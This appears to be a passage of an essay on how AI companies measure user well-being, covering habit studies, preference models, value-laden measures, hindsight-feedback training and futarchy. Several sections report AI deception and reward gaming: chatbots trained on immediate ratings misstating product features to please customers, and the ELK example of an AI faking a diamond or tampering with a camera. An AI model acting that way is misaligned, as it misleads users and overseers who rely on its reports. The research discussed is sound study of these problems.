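Habit is a more common problem for companies. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, describe a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. For three weeks, they paid one group $2.50 for each hour that participants cut from their social media use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group was still using social media 12 minutes a day less than people who had not received the offer, so cutting back had made it easier to keep using it less. People can therefore return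 to an app because they have used it before. An AI that creates such a habit in its users also produces the return visits that its maker uses to judge it.

Another group got a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. It was optional, but 89% used it, and on average people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks. Someone who trusted themselves to limit their use later would not pay for the tool. From these results and a model of how people choose, Allcott and colleagues estimated that 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, came from self-control problems. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for about a fifth of participants and over 100 for about an eighth.

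None of this shows that users would be better off with no social media. Allcott and colleagues estimate the yearly cost of overuse in the United States at about $20 billion, and cite estimates of the benefit of individual platforms that range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. But economists also infer those benefits from behaviour, so the estimates have the same problems with prices and with missing out.

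### Modelling the mistakes

Defenders of this view can accept all these problems and blame them on how companies interpret behaviour. If analysts know how impulse distorts choice, perhaps they can correct for it and recover what people really want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away.

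In their model a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to open the app and wants a certain amount of content. After each item there is a probability $q$ that it still wants more, so on average it wants $1/(1-q)$ items. There is also a probability $p$ that an item hooks the impulsive side, in which case the user goes on to the next item without thinking. The expected number of items the user consumes, $T$, is

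$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If each wanted item is worth $v$ on average and the time for any item is worth $w$ elsewhere, the expected net value of a visit is

$$\frac{v}{1-q} - wT$$

Suppose a user wants five videos ($q = 0.8$), each worth 3, and the time for each video is worth 1.

| Chance that a video hooks the user | Videos watched | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 15 − 6 = 9 |
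| 90% | 14 | 15 − 14 = 1 |
| 95% | 24 | 15 − 24 = −9 |

If a platform raises the chance from 50% to 90%, viewing more than doubles, but the user loses nearly all the benefit. At 95%, the user's reflective side expects a loss, so the heaviest user suddenly stops opening the app. The model supports a careful form of revealed satisfaction, in which return visits are better evidence than time spent, and longer visits by fewer people are a warning sign.

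Kleinberg and colleagues' account of what users want relies on more than behaviour, because they openly choose to treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's actual ones. They also suggest that platforms learn from design changes, for instance by checking which videos gain most when the next one starts automatically. But those conclusions depend on the designer's view of how the change affects impulse, and "cannot be inferred from data alone". The model also does not account for the fear of missing out, so a student who calmly opens TikTok every morning to avoid being left out would look like a satisfied user.

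Anwar and colleagues build a similar model for recommending films, in which people choose by a mixture of enrichment, the value they get from a film, and temptation, its immediate pull. One of them ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and then saw it on a 15-hour flight. To separate enrichment from temptation, the researchers need people's ratings as well as their choices, and they assume that ratings depend more on enrichment than choices do. This assumption is plausible, since people usually think longer about a rating than about what to watch, but the method still relies on the ratings that behaviour was supposed to replace.

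Such models generally need outside help because an observer sees only what a person does, which depends both on what the person wants and on how well they pursue it. Eating the chips fits a guest who wants them, a guest who wants to stop but cannot, and even a guest who hates chips and always does the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour can separate the wants from the errors, and that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. The observer has to add what they call "normative" assumptions. Some are hardly controversial, such as the assumption that people do not systematically aim at what they hate. Favouring a person's plans over their impulses is more open to dispute.

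Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid taking sides between a person's conflicting choices. On their rule, $x$ is better for a person than $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. In an example from Ferreira (2022), *Which choices merit deference*, Norah chooses an apple a week in advance but takes a chocolate bar on the day, so the rule ranks neither snack above the other. If the price someone puts on an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how a researcher asks, the rule implies only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

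This approach respects people's choices, but it leaves more comparisons open as more behaviour is observed, because a new observation can remove a ranking but cannot restore one. The analyst must also decide beforehand which features of a situation matter. In Norah's case, the analyst has to treat the week's delay as a change in circumstances, not in the goods themselves. If an apple now and an apple next week were different goods, her choices would not conflict.

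To get firmer answers, Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard suspect choices on other evidence. This can easily become circular if the analyst identifies mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, but infers those preferences from choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim avoids the circle by counting a choice as a mistake only if it rests on a misunderstanding of the facts, so calling it a mistake is not a value judgment. Norma's choice of the yellow box qualifies because she wrongly thought it held bananas, which anyone can establish without judging which fruit is better. Similarly, a researcher could discard a user's decision to follow an AI's advice if the AI had given the wrong interest rate.

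Scrolling at midnight is different because most people who do it know what another hour will be like, and knew it that morning when they planned to go to bed early. Bernheim sees no objective ground for overruling a well-informed choice merely because an analyst would weigh things differently, so his method may leave the case undecided. A company that wants a verdict has to decide whether the morning plan or the midnight choice counts. The fact that people pay for time limits does not settle this, because they buy the limits in calm moments, and the question is whether choices made in calm moments should override the others. Norah might say a week later that she was right to take the chocolate, and Ferreira would accept her answer, but someone would have to ask her for it.

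The decision to favour calm moments is a valuation. Bernheim also doubts that people have a complete set of true preferences for analysts to recover. He thinks they more likely combine their many feelings and concerns only when they have to choose or answer a question. If so, the worker who turned down the offer back home made a new valuation of the two lives by refusing, rather than consulting an existing ranking. The company simply did not have to ask for that valuation.

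## The view that the value judgment sits inside the measure

A company that measures life satisfaction relies on workers' ratings of their own lives, and a company that tracks behaviour relies on workers' decisions to stay. In both cases the worker makes the value judgment and the company only records it. Some philosophers think every outcome standard depends on a value judgment in some similar way. On their view, the facts alone cannot show that a result is good, because whoever designed the measure had to decide what counts as well-being or harm.

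### From an observation to a good result

The argument descends from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who complained that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. Applied to outcomes, it runs as follows:

1. An observation counts as a good or bad result only under some standard of what is good.
2. No observation supplies that standard by itself.
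3. The standard therefore has to come from a valuation that somebody has made.
4. So whenever anyone calls an observed outcome good or bad, somebody's valuation is in use.

The worker's raise is a good result only by a standard that counts higher pay as good. Someone might try to justify that standard with another observation, such as that better-paid people report more satisfaction. That helps only if satisfaction is good, and observing that satisfied people live longer raises the same question about long life. The justifications end when someone accepts something as good without further measurement.

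An outcome standard therefore always involves a value judgment, but people don't have to make a new one in every case. The nurses with their thermometers, for example, rely on an old judgment. An old judgment can also be safer than a new one, because a persuasive answer from an AI can mislead the rater reading it but cannot change a standard that people had already fixed. So the argument refutes the claim that results remove human judgment, but leaves open whether they can ease the rater problem.

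The second step doesn't make facts irrelevant to values either. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova quotes fellow philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who points out that observations can support a scientific theory even though they can't logically prove it. For example, researchers who learned what happened to people after a divorce came to treat it as an opportunity for personal growth as well as a loss. The facts changed what they counted as a bad outcome, but only because they already believed that personal growth is worth having.

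### Words that describe and evaluate at once

A value judgment is easy to overlook when it is part of an ordinary word's meaning. Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates something. "Harm" describes an effect on somebody and marks it as bad. "Flourishing" suggests that a person is healthy, active and close to others, and that this is a good way to be. "Good" and "right" are thin, because they evaluate something but barely describe it.

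An AI company that sets out to reduce social harm has to decide what counts as harm before it can measure it. For example, its engineers have to decide whether a divorce or a family quarrel about politics is a harm.

Alexandrova calls findings that depend on such decisions "mixed claims". A mixed claim is a hypothesis about a cause or a correlation in which a value standard defines at least one of the variables. One of her examples is that long commutes go with lower well-being. Researchers can time commutes and test whether the journey lowers well-being or whether commuters are, in her words, "grim characters to start with". But they also have to decide whether lower well-being means worse moods, less satisfaction with life or poorer functioning, and they could not settle that with better evidence about commuters.

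The choice of measure limits what researchers can find. If they rely on life satisfaction questionnaires, they cannot find that someone who complains constantly is doing well, and if they measure only moods, they cannot find that a tortured artist is, no matter how warmly the artist endorses their own life.

The choice of measure also changes results that matter for policy. In *Happiness* (2011), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher Daniel Haybron describes a worldwide survey in which income had a correlation of 0.44 with how people rated their lives (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but only 0.17 with positive feelings and −0.09 with negative ones. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, add that having friends to count on and choosing how to spend one's time were more closely related to feelings than to life ratings. An AI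 trained on life ratings could recommend moves like the worker's more often than one trained on feelings, even if both were measured accurately.

### Adding an "if"

Researchers could try to stay out of the dispute by stating their assumptions. The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued in 1961 that a scientist can estimate how far something meets a standard without endorsing the standard. The finding about the job move would then read: "If well-being is life satisfaction, the worker is doing as well as before." Someone who thinks well-being is pleasure could accept that sentence, because it does not claim that well-being is life satisfaction.

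Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose which "if" to study. Researchers could adopt the view of the community they are studying, but people within a community disagree, and any rule for settling their disagreement is itself a value judgment. Studying every view is impossible once the list includes, for instance, well-being as knowledge of God. Researchers could leave the choice to philosophers or elected politicians, but she objects that value questions keep coming up during the research, so nobody could settle them all at the start. A psychologist who wants to measure "authentic" happiness has to decide what makes happiness authentic, and then make more value judgments about how to detect it.

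In *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, Holroyd accepts much of this criticism but defends the "if". Stating the condition discourages other researchers from applying a finding to a different definition of the same word, and prompts them to test whether the finding holds under that definition too. But choosing the condition takes a value judgment, so in Holroyd's view Nagel's method only pushes the judgment one step back.

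A company training an AI has less freedom than a scientist. It can publish findings under several different conditions, but to reward the AI for one outcome over another, it has to act as though one of those conditions were true.

### How questionnaires pass their tests

Psychologists usually test a measure through construct validation, which might seem a neutral way to choose one because it relies on statistics. They describe what they want to measure, write questions about it, and check whether the answers fit the patterns they expect.

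Diener and colleagues tested the Satisfaction with Life Scale in 1985. A single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the answers, which suggested that all five statements measured the same thing. *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* reports that scores also correlated at 0.62 to 0.68 with people's answers to single questions about their lives. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, scores correlated at 0.43 with ratings from a long interview about how active they had remained and how far they directed their own learning. That last result supports the scale only for someone who expects an active old age to be more satisfying than a quiet one.

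Alexandrova and Haybron approve of the idea behind such tests, which is to adjust theory and instrument to each other, much as physicists did with temperature and thermometers. They object that in practice psychologists avoid theory and rely on statistics. Two measures could both correlate with money, relationships, health and work, yet differ on whether money or relationships matter more. Both could pass, because each pattern looks plausible. The statistics cannot show which measure is right, since how much money matters to well-being is among the things researchers hoped to learn by using the measure.

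A real example is PANAS, a popular 20-word questionnaire about mood. It asks people how attentive, alert or determined they feel, among other things, but leaves out joy, sadness, anxiety and tranquillity. Its designers began with a long list of English mood words and dropped those that made little difference to the statistical results. "Attentive" may have been kept because the answers to it followed an unusual pattern, not because anyone thought attentiveness matters more than joy.

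Alexandrova and Haybron also want researchers to check whether a measure reflects what is important about the thing it measures, which they call normative validity. At the very least, it should count against a measure if its subject is not important under any theory of well-being. A company could easily apply this test to its own records by asking, for instance, whether the number of messages a user sends matters under any such theory.

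### Opening the judgment to the people affected

Alexandrova would let scientists keep making mixed claims, but she wants to prevent two abuses of them. The first is imposing a standard that the people under study have good reason to reject, as when economists propose to measure a nation's well-being only by its citizens' feelings and the citizens also care about kindness or justice. The second is failing to notice that one is applying a standard, as when a British Treasury economist told a civil servant Alexandrova knew that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

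To remedy this, Alexandrova proposes that researchers first state which view of well-being their measure assumes and acknowledge the alternatives, then check whether the finding holds on the other main views. Sometimes it does. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, she mentions refugee children crossing Europe alone, who by and large all need safety, sustenance and care. On almost any theory, a child without these is badly off, so researchers can measure the lack of them without first settling what well-being is.

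Where the answer does depend on the theory, as with income, she wants the people affected to help choose the measure, alongside scientists, other scholars and the officials who will use the results. Her model is a consultation that Britain's Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012. The office published a draft list of what national well-being includes and asked the public whether the list was complete and well balanced. The final measure covers life satisfaction, happiness, a sense of meaning, life expectancy and education. She would also have small groups hear the case for each option before deciding.

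This remedy opens the value judgment to public discussion rather than trying to discover the true theory of well-being. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova argues that the science is legitimate if researchers make its value judgments openly and include the people concerned, whether or not they get well-being "right".

Among the account's critics, Stamenkovic (2024) argues in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'* that values from outside science should have as little influence as possible when scientists accept or reject a claim. One fear behind such views is that values amount to wishful thinking. Lewens replies in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science* that a good ethical argument is disciplined in its own way and involves more than saying what one wishes were true.

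In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, a review of Alexandrova's 2017 book, Besser suspects that the book leaves too little work for philosophy. Alexandrova denies that pleasure is the whole of a child's well-being but says this is no criticism of hedonism in general. Besser doubts that these two positions are compatible. Besser also thinks some readers will find Alexandrova too quick to leave disputes to politics. A consultation can establish which standard people accept, but a hedonist may reply that most people are wrong about what is good for them.

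Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, criticise her more hopeful claim that proper validation can justify confidence that questionnaires measure well-being. They argue that a test builds confidence in a theory only if the theory could have failed it. Suppose one theory says that students do well by developing their talents, but a questionnaire based on it has no connection with depression or anxiety. Suppose also that a questionnaire based on pleasure fits better with students' social lives and satisfaction. A psychologist would normally take this as evidence for the pleasure theory.

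Many moral philosophers would not accept that data can overturn a theory of well-being. They think careful argument settles what is good for people, and that no pattern in a survey could show that developing one's talents is not good for them. Fred Feldman, for example, reports that he looked for psychological research that bears on the philosophical questions about happiness and found none. Validation cannot reassure someone with that view, so Alexandrova's defence works only for people who already accept that data can overturn such a theory.

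If data can do that, the second step of the original argument looks weaker, because observation would help to supply the standard. But the psychologist in the example counts the lack of a link with depression against the talent theory only because they already believe that depression is bad for students, so data can correct one value judgment here with the help of another.

### What goes into a rating of 7

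Measuring life satisfaction requires a value judgment from the respondent as well as from the researcher who chose the question. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Haybron argues that an honest and thoughtful person often has no uniquely correct answer to give. People care about many things that have no common unit, so someone reviewing the ups and downs of their life might as reasonably call it a 4 as a 7. They also have to decide how good a life must be to count as satisfactory, and their values may not settle that. One person might reasonably be content with a 2, while another requires a 9.

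A person's ideals and circumstances can then change the answer. Someone who values gratitude has a reason to be satisfied, while someone who fears complacency has a reason not to be. A person may feel very satisfied with life after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion, without being mistaken either time. Haybron also imagines a cancer patient who is more satisfied than before the diagnosis, because he now cares more about fortitude and gratitude, but who still believes he is worse off.

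Two people with equally good lives can therefore give different scores. Suppose two sisters have similar jobs, marriages and health, and care about the same things to the same degree. One thinks people should be grateful for what they have, and answers 8. The other thinks contentment makes people lazy, and answers 5. This is a different problem from the one Plant discussed, which was whether people use the numbers in the same way. Both sisters may understand the scale and report their satisfaction accurately, but they apply different standards to their lives.

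The same can happen within one person, so the worker's unchanged 7 need not mean the two lives were equally good. The worker may have compared themselves with old schoolfriends before the move and with wealthier colleagues afterwards, so their standard may have risen as their life improved. Or they may have lost a good deal and answered 7 because they felt nobody on such a salary has a right to complain. In that case the worker's mother could be right that the move did harm, even though the worker answered honestly.

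Defenders of life satisfaction measures can reply that people are entitled to set their own standards. Haybron grants that this is much of the appeal of these measures, since it fits the liberal idea that each person should decide how well their own life is going. But the cancer patient thinks he is worse off even though his score went up, so a company that relied on the score would be overruling his own judgment.

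A better defence is that inaccurate ratings can still be used to compare groups. Haybron himself points out that many inaccurate thermometers could still show that Minnesota is colder than Florida. A randomised trial can balance out differences like the sisters', along with differences in how people use the scale. The evidence that trivial things distort the answers has also weakened. In one experiment people rated their lives higher after finding a dime, but Lange and Grünbaum note that some replications have found most such effects small or absent.

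The defence fails if the AI changes the standard people use to judge their lives. A chatbot that kept encouraging its users to be grateful could raise their life-satisfaction scores while their jobs, friendships and health stayed the same. Someone who identifies well-being with life satisfaction would count that as a real gain, but anyone else would want to know whether the users' lives had improved.

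### If well-being is a natural state

The argument so far depends on counting a decision about what well-being is as a value judgment. Some naturalists deny that it is one. They think well-being is identical to some natural state, such as pleasure, in the way that water is H₂O. The philosopher Michael Bishop, for instance, describes well-being as a causal network. On this view, the standard in the original argument comes from a fact about the world rather than from anyone's valuation, so the third step fails.

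In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would show exactly how happy a person is. If well-being is pleasure, reading a hedonimeter is no more evaluative than reading a blood pressure monitor. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, discusses a prominent account on which an instrument is valid because what it measures causes what it detects. The worker's pleasure would change the hedonimeter's reading whatever anyone thought of pleasure. The hedonimeter would also avoid Haybron's problem, because the worker would not have to rate their life. Real surveys can partly avoid it by asking people to report how they feel rather than to judge their lives.

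This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that taking the reading must itself be a value judgment. But somebody still has to judge that a blood pressure of 150 is bad for the patient, as with a fever. Likewise, the hedonimeter would show only how much pleasure the worker had. The claim that this is how well the worker's life was going would come from hedonism.

People can accept that someone is happy and reject the claim that happiness is good for that person. Haybron mentions an intellectual who thinks that only ignoramuses can be happy and pities them for it. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, likewise separates the question of what happiness is from the question of what is in itself good for a person.

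The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that whatever natural property someone names, people can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Naturalists reply that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. That is a fair reply, because a question can seem open to people who do not yet know the answer. But chemists could settle the question about water by analysing samples that everyone agreed were water. People do not agree in the same way about which lives are good, as the dispute over Nozick's experience machine shows.

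Somebody therefore still has to accept hedonism based on arguments about what is good for people. If hedonism is true, they are recognising a fact, and Alexandrova allows for this because philosophers disagree about whether moral claims state facts. Accepting hedonism is still a value judgment, and it may be mistaken. Under naturalism, people could make that judgment once, when they accept the theory, instead of every time they look at a result. But they may also have to decide more than whether pleasure is good. Some psychologists have claimed that flourishing requires more than three times as much positive feeling as negative, while hedonists have traditionally required only more positive than negative.

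Suppose a company has settled all this, and its hedonimeter shows that the worker's days were more pleasant before the move. The worker says the move was right anyway, because the career was worth some dull evenings. As long as the company stands by hedonism, it can record a loss without judging the case. If the worker's answer makes the company wonder whether pleasure is all that matters, it has begun to make a new value judgment.

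## The view that a later judgment is a better one

The company may have no reason to avoid that new judgment. Supporters of hindsight feedback accept that someone still has to judge how good the results are. They want that person to wait until the results are in, because forecasts are the easiest thing for an AI to distort.

A company that rewards its chatbot for high first-day ratings also rewards it for making the future sound better than it will be. The chatbot can tell a worker considering a move that the new city is friendly and that flights home are cheap. Two years later, the worker can rate that advice knowing what the flights cost.

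### Rating a purchase after it arrives

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this argument into a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. The method relies on a distinction between two estimates of how useful a conversation with a chatbot was. Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether a television has a very sharp "8K" screen, $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and $\theta$ is what the customer cares about. $U(s, z; \theta)$ is how well things can be expected to go for the customer. It depends on $z$ because what people believe affects what they buy.

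The foresight value averages $U$ over what the customer believes about the world after the conversation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s, z; \theta)\right]$$

The hindsight value averages it over the probabilities $P$ in a separate model of the world, which the conversation cannot influence:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[U(s, z; \theta)\right]$$

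Suppose a television with an 8K screen is worth 1 to the customer and one without it is worth −1. The chatbot has left the customer 90% sure that a certain set has the screen, but the real chance is 10%. If the customer buys it, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A more persuasive chatbot could push the foresight value towards 1, but it could improve the hindsight value only by leading the customer to do something else.

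Exposing real people to the results of bad advice would be slow and unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the customers as well as the results. Their main setting was an online shop:

1. A large language model plays a customer who must have one particular feature. The customer sees three products but not their details.
2. The customer questions the shop's chatbot, which has a table of every product's features and price.
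3. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
4. The simulation shows the customer whether the purchase has the required feature.
5. After visiting two such shops, the customer picks the one with the better service, and developers train the chatbot to produce more conversations like the preferred one.

The baseline, immediate feedback, leaves out the fourth step. Everything else is ordinary preference training, with 10,000 comparisons for each kind of shop or service.

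### Higher ratings and worse purchases

As training with immediate feedback went on, the simulated customers became more satisfied and their purchases got worse. In one version, satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while "true utility", the researchers' own score for the purchase, fell to −0.71. The only negative score a purchase could get was −1, for lacking the required feature, so at least 71% of customers must have bought a product without it. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility both rose during training and ended at 0.41 and 0.18. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed a similar pattern.

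The simulated results did not have to be very accurate, since utility still reached 0.12 when the small chatbot model predicted them itself instead of a model ten times its size. The effects also extended beyond shopping. On a test of spotting invented answers to questions, accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training with immediate feedback but was 58% after training with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with the finished chatbots. Each person received a requirement, talked to one chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the product.

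| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned the results, they could hardly tell the chatbots apart. This is strong evidence for the claim about forecasts, at least for shopping, because one added fact revealed a difference that did not show in the first rating. The study took about five minutes and nobody used a television at home, so it is not evidence about how people judge results that unfold over years.

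### A score with its values already settled

The researchers calculated true utility with a fixed rule:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one example, a customer wants the cheapest 8K television. Options A and C are both 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but the shop's table does not give its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended B and said it was 8K. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C. Buying C scores 1, buying A scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77, and buying B scores −1 if it is not 8K.

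Before the first conversation, the experimenters had decided how much an 8K screen matters and how bad a mistake is, so nobody had to decide either later. Suppose the only affordable set has a probability $p$ of being suitable. Its expected score is $p - (1 - p)$, which is better than buying nothing if $p$ is above one half. If a wrong purchase counted as −3 instead of −1, the customer should buy only if $p$ were above three quarters. A customer who can return the set easily might prefer the first rule, and one who has saved for a year might prefer the second, but the experiment could not show which rule is right.

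The people in the human study did make new value judgments when they rated the service a second time, but these were easy because the researchers had told them what their needs were. The gains were therefore in prediction and honesty, since the values were already settled.

The theory behind the method makes the same assumption. The same $\theta$ appears in the foresight and the hindsight value, so the later judge differs from the earlier one only in what they know. Liang and colleagues prove that a judge who has seen enough of the future will choose almost as if they had seen all of it. After $N$ steps, the part still unseen can change the comparison by at most

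$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, and $\bar{r} - \underline{r}$ is the gap between the best and worst that can happen in one step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the gap is 1, the limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 0.05 after 50 steps. The proof limits the error from what the judge has not seen. It takes for granted that the judge correctly values what they have seen.

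### From televisions to the job move

The method would simulate two years in the new city and show the worker the result before asking for a rating of the advice. A chatbot could no longer earn a high rating by overselling the city. But the worker has no single requirement like an 8K screen. Given the same facts, the move succeeds if the requirement is a raise of at least 20%, but fails and scores −1 if the requirement is seeing the parents at least once a month.

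The simulation would also be much harder, because it would have to generate the worker's friendships, evenings and phone calls, whereas in the shop it only had to check the chosen product against a table. A simulator that showed everyone who moves as cheerful would train the AI to recommend moving, even if the conversation had no influence on the simulation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complex processes need other forms of simulation, and that people value identical results differently.

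Supporters can reply that real hindsight improves the valuation as well as the forecast. Someone who has lived far from their family knows what that is like, and some desire theories give special authority to the preferences of well-informed people. This is a good reason to ask the worker rather than a stranger, but a weaker reason to trust the answer completely, because the worker has lived only one of the two lives.

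Even the shop example had this problem. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the more expensive one and later saw that it met the requirement. The customer had no reason to complain, because hindsight showed only the product they had bought. The fixed score was 770/950 = 0.81 instead of 1, but only because the researchers knew all the prices, and nobody has comparable information about the other lives the worker could have had.

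Someone also has to choose when to ask the worker, who might call the move a mistake after three lonely months, a success after two years, and a mistake again when a parent falls ill.

### Settling the values before the results

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different way to separate the value judgment from the forecast. In the form of government described in *Futarchy* (Hanson 2000), elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and officials calculate it after the fact. Speculators bet on which policies will raise national welfare, and the government adopts a policy if the market expects that policy to raise it. Hanson argues that democracies often combine information badly, while speculative markets do it very well. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson 2013) develops this argument in detail.

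*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* proposes leaving forecasts to speculators, who lose money if they are wrong. A speculator who talks up a bad policy gains nothing when the welfare figures come out. The paper says the agencies that measure welfare should monitor one another and be independent of other institutions. Voters may also count some actions as good or bad in themselves.

Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he wanted to reform how democracies gather information and "leave the value part alone". He does not claim that markets can find out what is worth having. In hindsight feedback, people give a verdict once the results are known, whereas Hanson's voters commit to a definition beforehand, which the agencies then apply. Under his approach, the worker would have to state before moving how much extra income makes up for a missed visit. They could not then change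 the standard to make the result look better. But until they next revised the definition, they also could not use anything they learned in the new city about how much the visits matter.

### Leaving the verdict to people in the future

An AI that plans far ahead may produce results that nobody alive today can judge well. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) starts with the simpler problem of results that only appear good. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people judge the AI's plans by what a camera is likely to show. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, looks as good to them as one that stops a thief. Christiano and colleagues want to train the AI to report what it knows about the diamond, so that people can judge what actually happened.

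An appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* proposes that future people whom the AI has kept safe, rather than the AI itself, judge whether the consequences are good. The AI would also gather resources for them to use once they had worked out what they wanted. People today would choose whom to trust for the next short step, those people would choose again, and so on, so nobody today would have to pick the final judges.

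Small errors could build up along such a chain. According to the appendix, ordinary life carries the same risk, since people make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow. Another objection is that no AI could predict what people in the distant future will want. The appendix's answer is that the AI doesn't need to know much, because it can expect those people to be unhappy if they have lost all power over their own affairs.

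An AI could still seek approval by making its judges easier to please. To prevent this, the proposal would have people from one possible future evaluate a different one. According to the appendix, however, those judges may have different preferences from anyone living in the future they are judging. In the worker's case, this would be like asking the version who stayed at home to rate the life of the one who left. The two could disagree without either being wrong about the facts.

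The proposal explicitly postpones the value judgment. *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a discussion of the plan, quotes a comment saying that the proposal does not replace people's own decisions about what they value. It suits decisions where almost any future judge would want the same thing, such as to be alive and free to choose. It is less useful when something is lost by waiting. For example, the worker could keep both options open by asking the employer for another year, but the parents would be a year older.

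### Training on regret

Anderson and colleagues apply later judgment to advice people already ask for. One of their examples is a person who keeps asking an AI for reassurance about mixed romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can stop the person from facing the truth, but ratings of individual replies would not show this.

They describe three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first comes from scoring each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user see another person's perspective. The second comes from a model trained to predict how a conversation will turn out. The third comes from comparing whole conversations by what people later report, and preferring those that end in less regret or greater clarity.

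Regret is a plausible sign of bad advice and progress towards goals is a plausible sign of good advice, but the two can conflict. A worker may make excellent progress towards a career and later regret having wanted it. Regret also depends on what people know about the alternatives, so a customer who unknowingly overpaid for a dishwasher would report none. Anderson and colleagues do not commit to one theory of well-being and want training to balance several objectives, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give regret relative to progress.

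They answer four objections:

- An AI that aims at long-term well-being may seem intrusive or moralising. Anderson and colleagues would keep the ordinary mode as the default and let users choose the other one.
- Follow-up surveys are noisy and could lead to surveillance. They agree that measurement is difficult, and ask for voluntary surveys that collect as little as possible. They add that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives in the long run, and nobody checks how.
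- Any such objective imposes contested values. Their answer is that users should choose whether the AI simply carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them. The AI should give reasons when it disagrees, and users should be able to overrule it.
- Companies could get the same benefits by redesigning the product, without changing the training. They reply that a model trained for approval would keep working against the new design.

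The answer to the third objection only partly succeeds because, as Anderson and colleagues recognise, defaults and labels can still steer users. Someone who chooses to be challenged agrees to some discomfort without choosing the definition of well-being that determines when the AI challenges them. The company could at least publish that definition, as Anderson and colleagues recommend.

### When knowing the result misleads

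All these proposals except Hanson's rely on people judging better once they know what happened, but psychologists have found that they can judge worse. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told 20 students about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The doctor knew the same facts and decided to operate in both versions of the case, but the students' average rating of the decision, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

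Most of the students the researchers asked said the outcome should not count, but they showed the bias anyway. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. On average, participants rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Only 44 participants said the outcome should be ignored, and even their ratings averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death.

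The bias can also lead people to trust the wrong decision-maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let another student bet for them on drawing a red card. The other student had first picked a deck with an unknown mix of colours, and then an ordinary deck. Switching decks was sensible after drawing a black card from the unknown deck, but not after drawing a red one. Yet when the other student had won both times, 13 people became more willing to hand over the decision and 1 became less willing. When the other student had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

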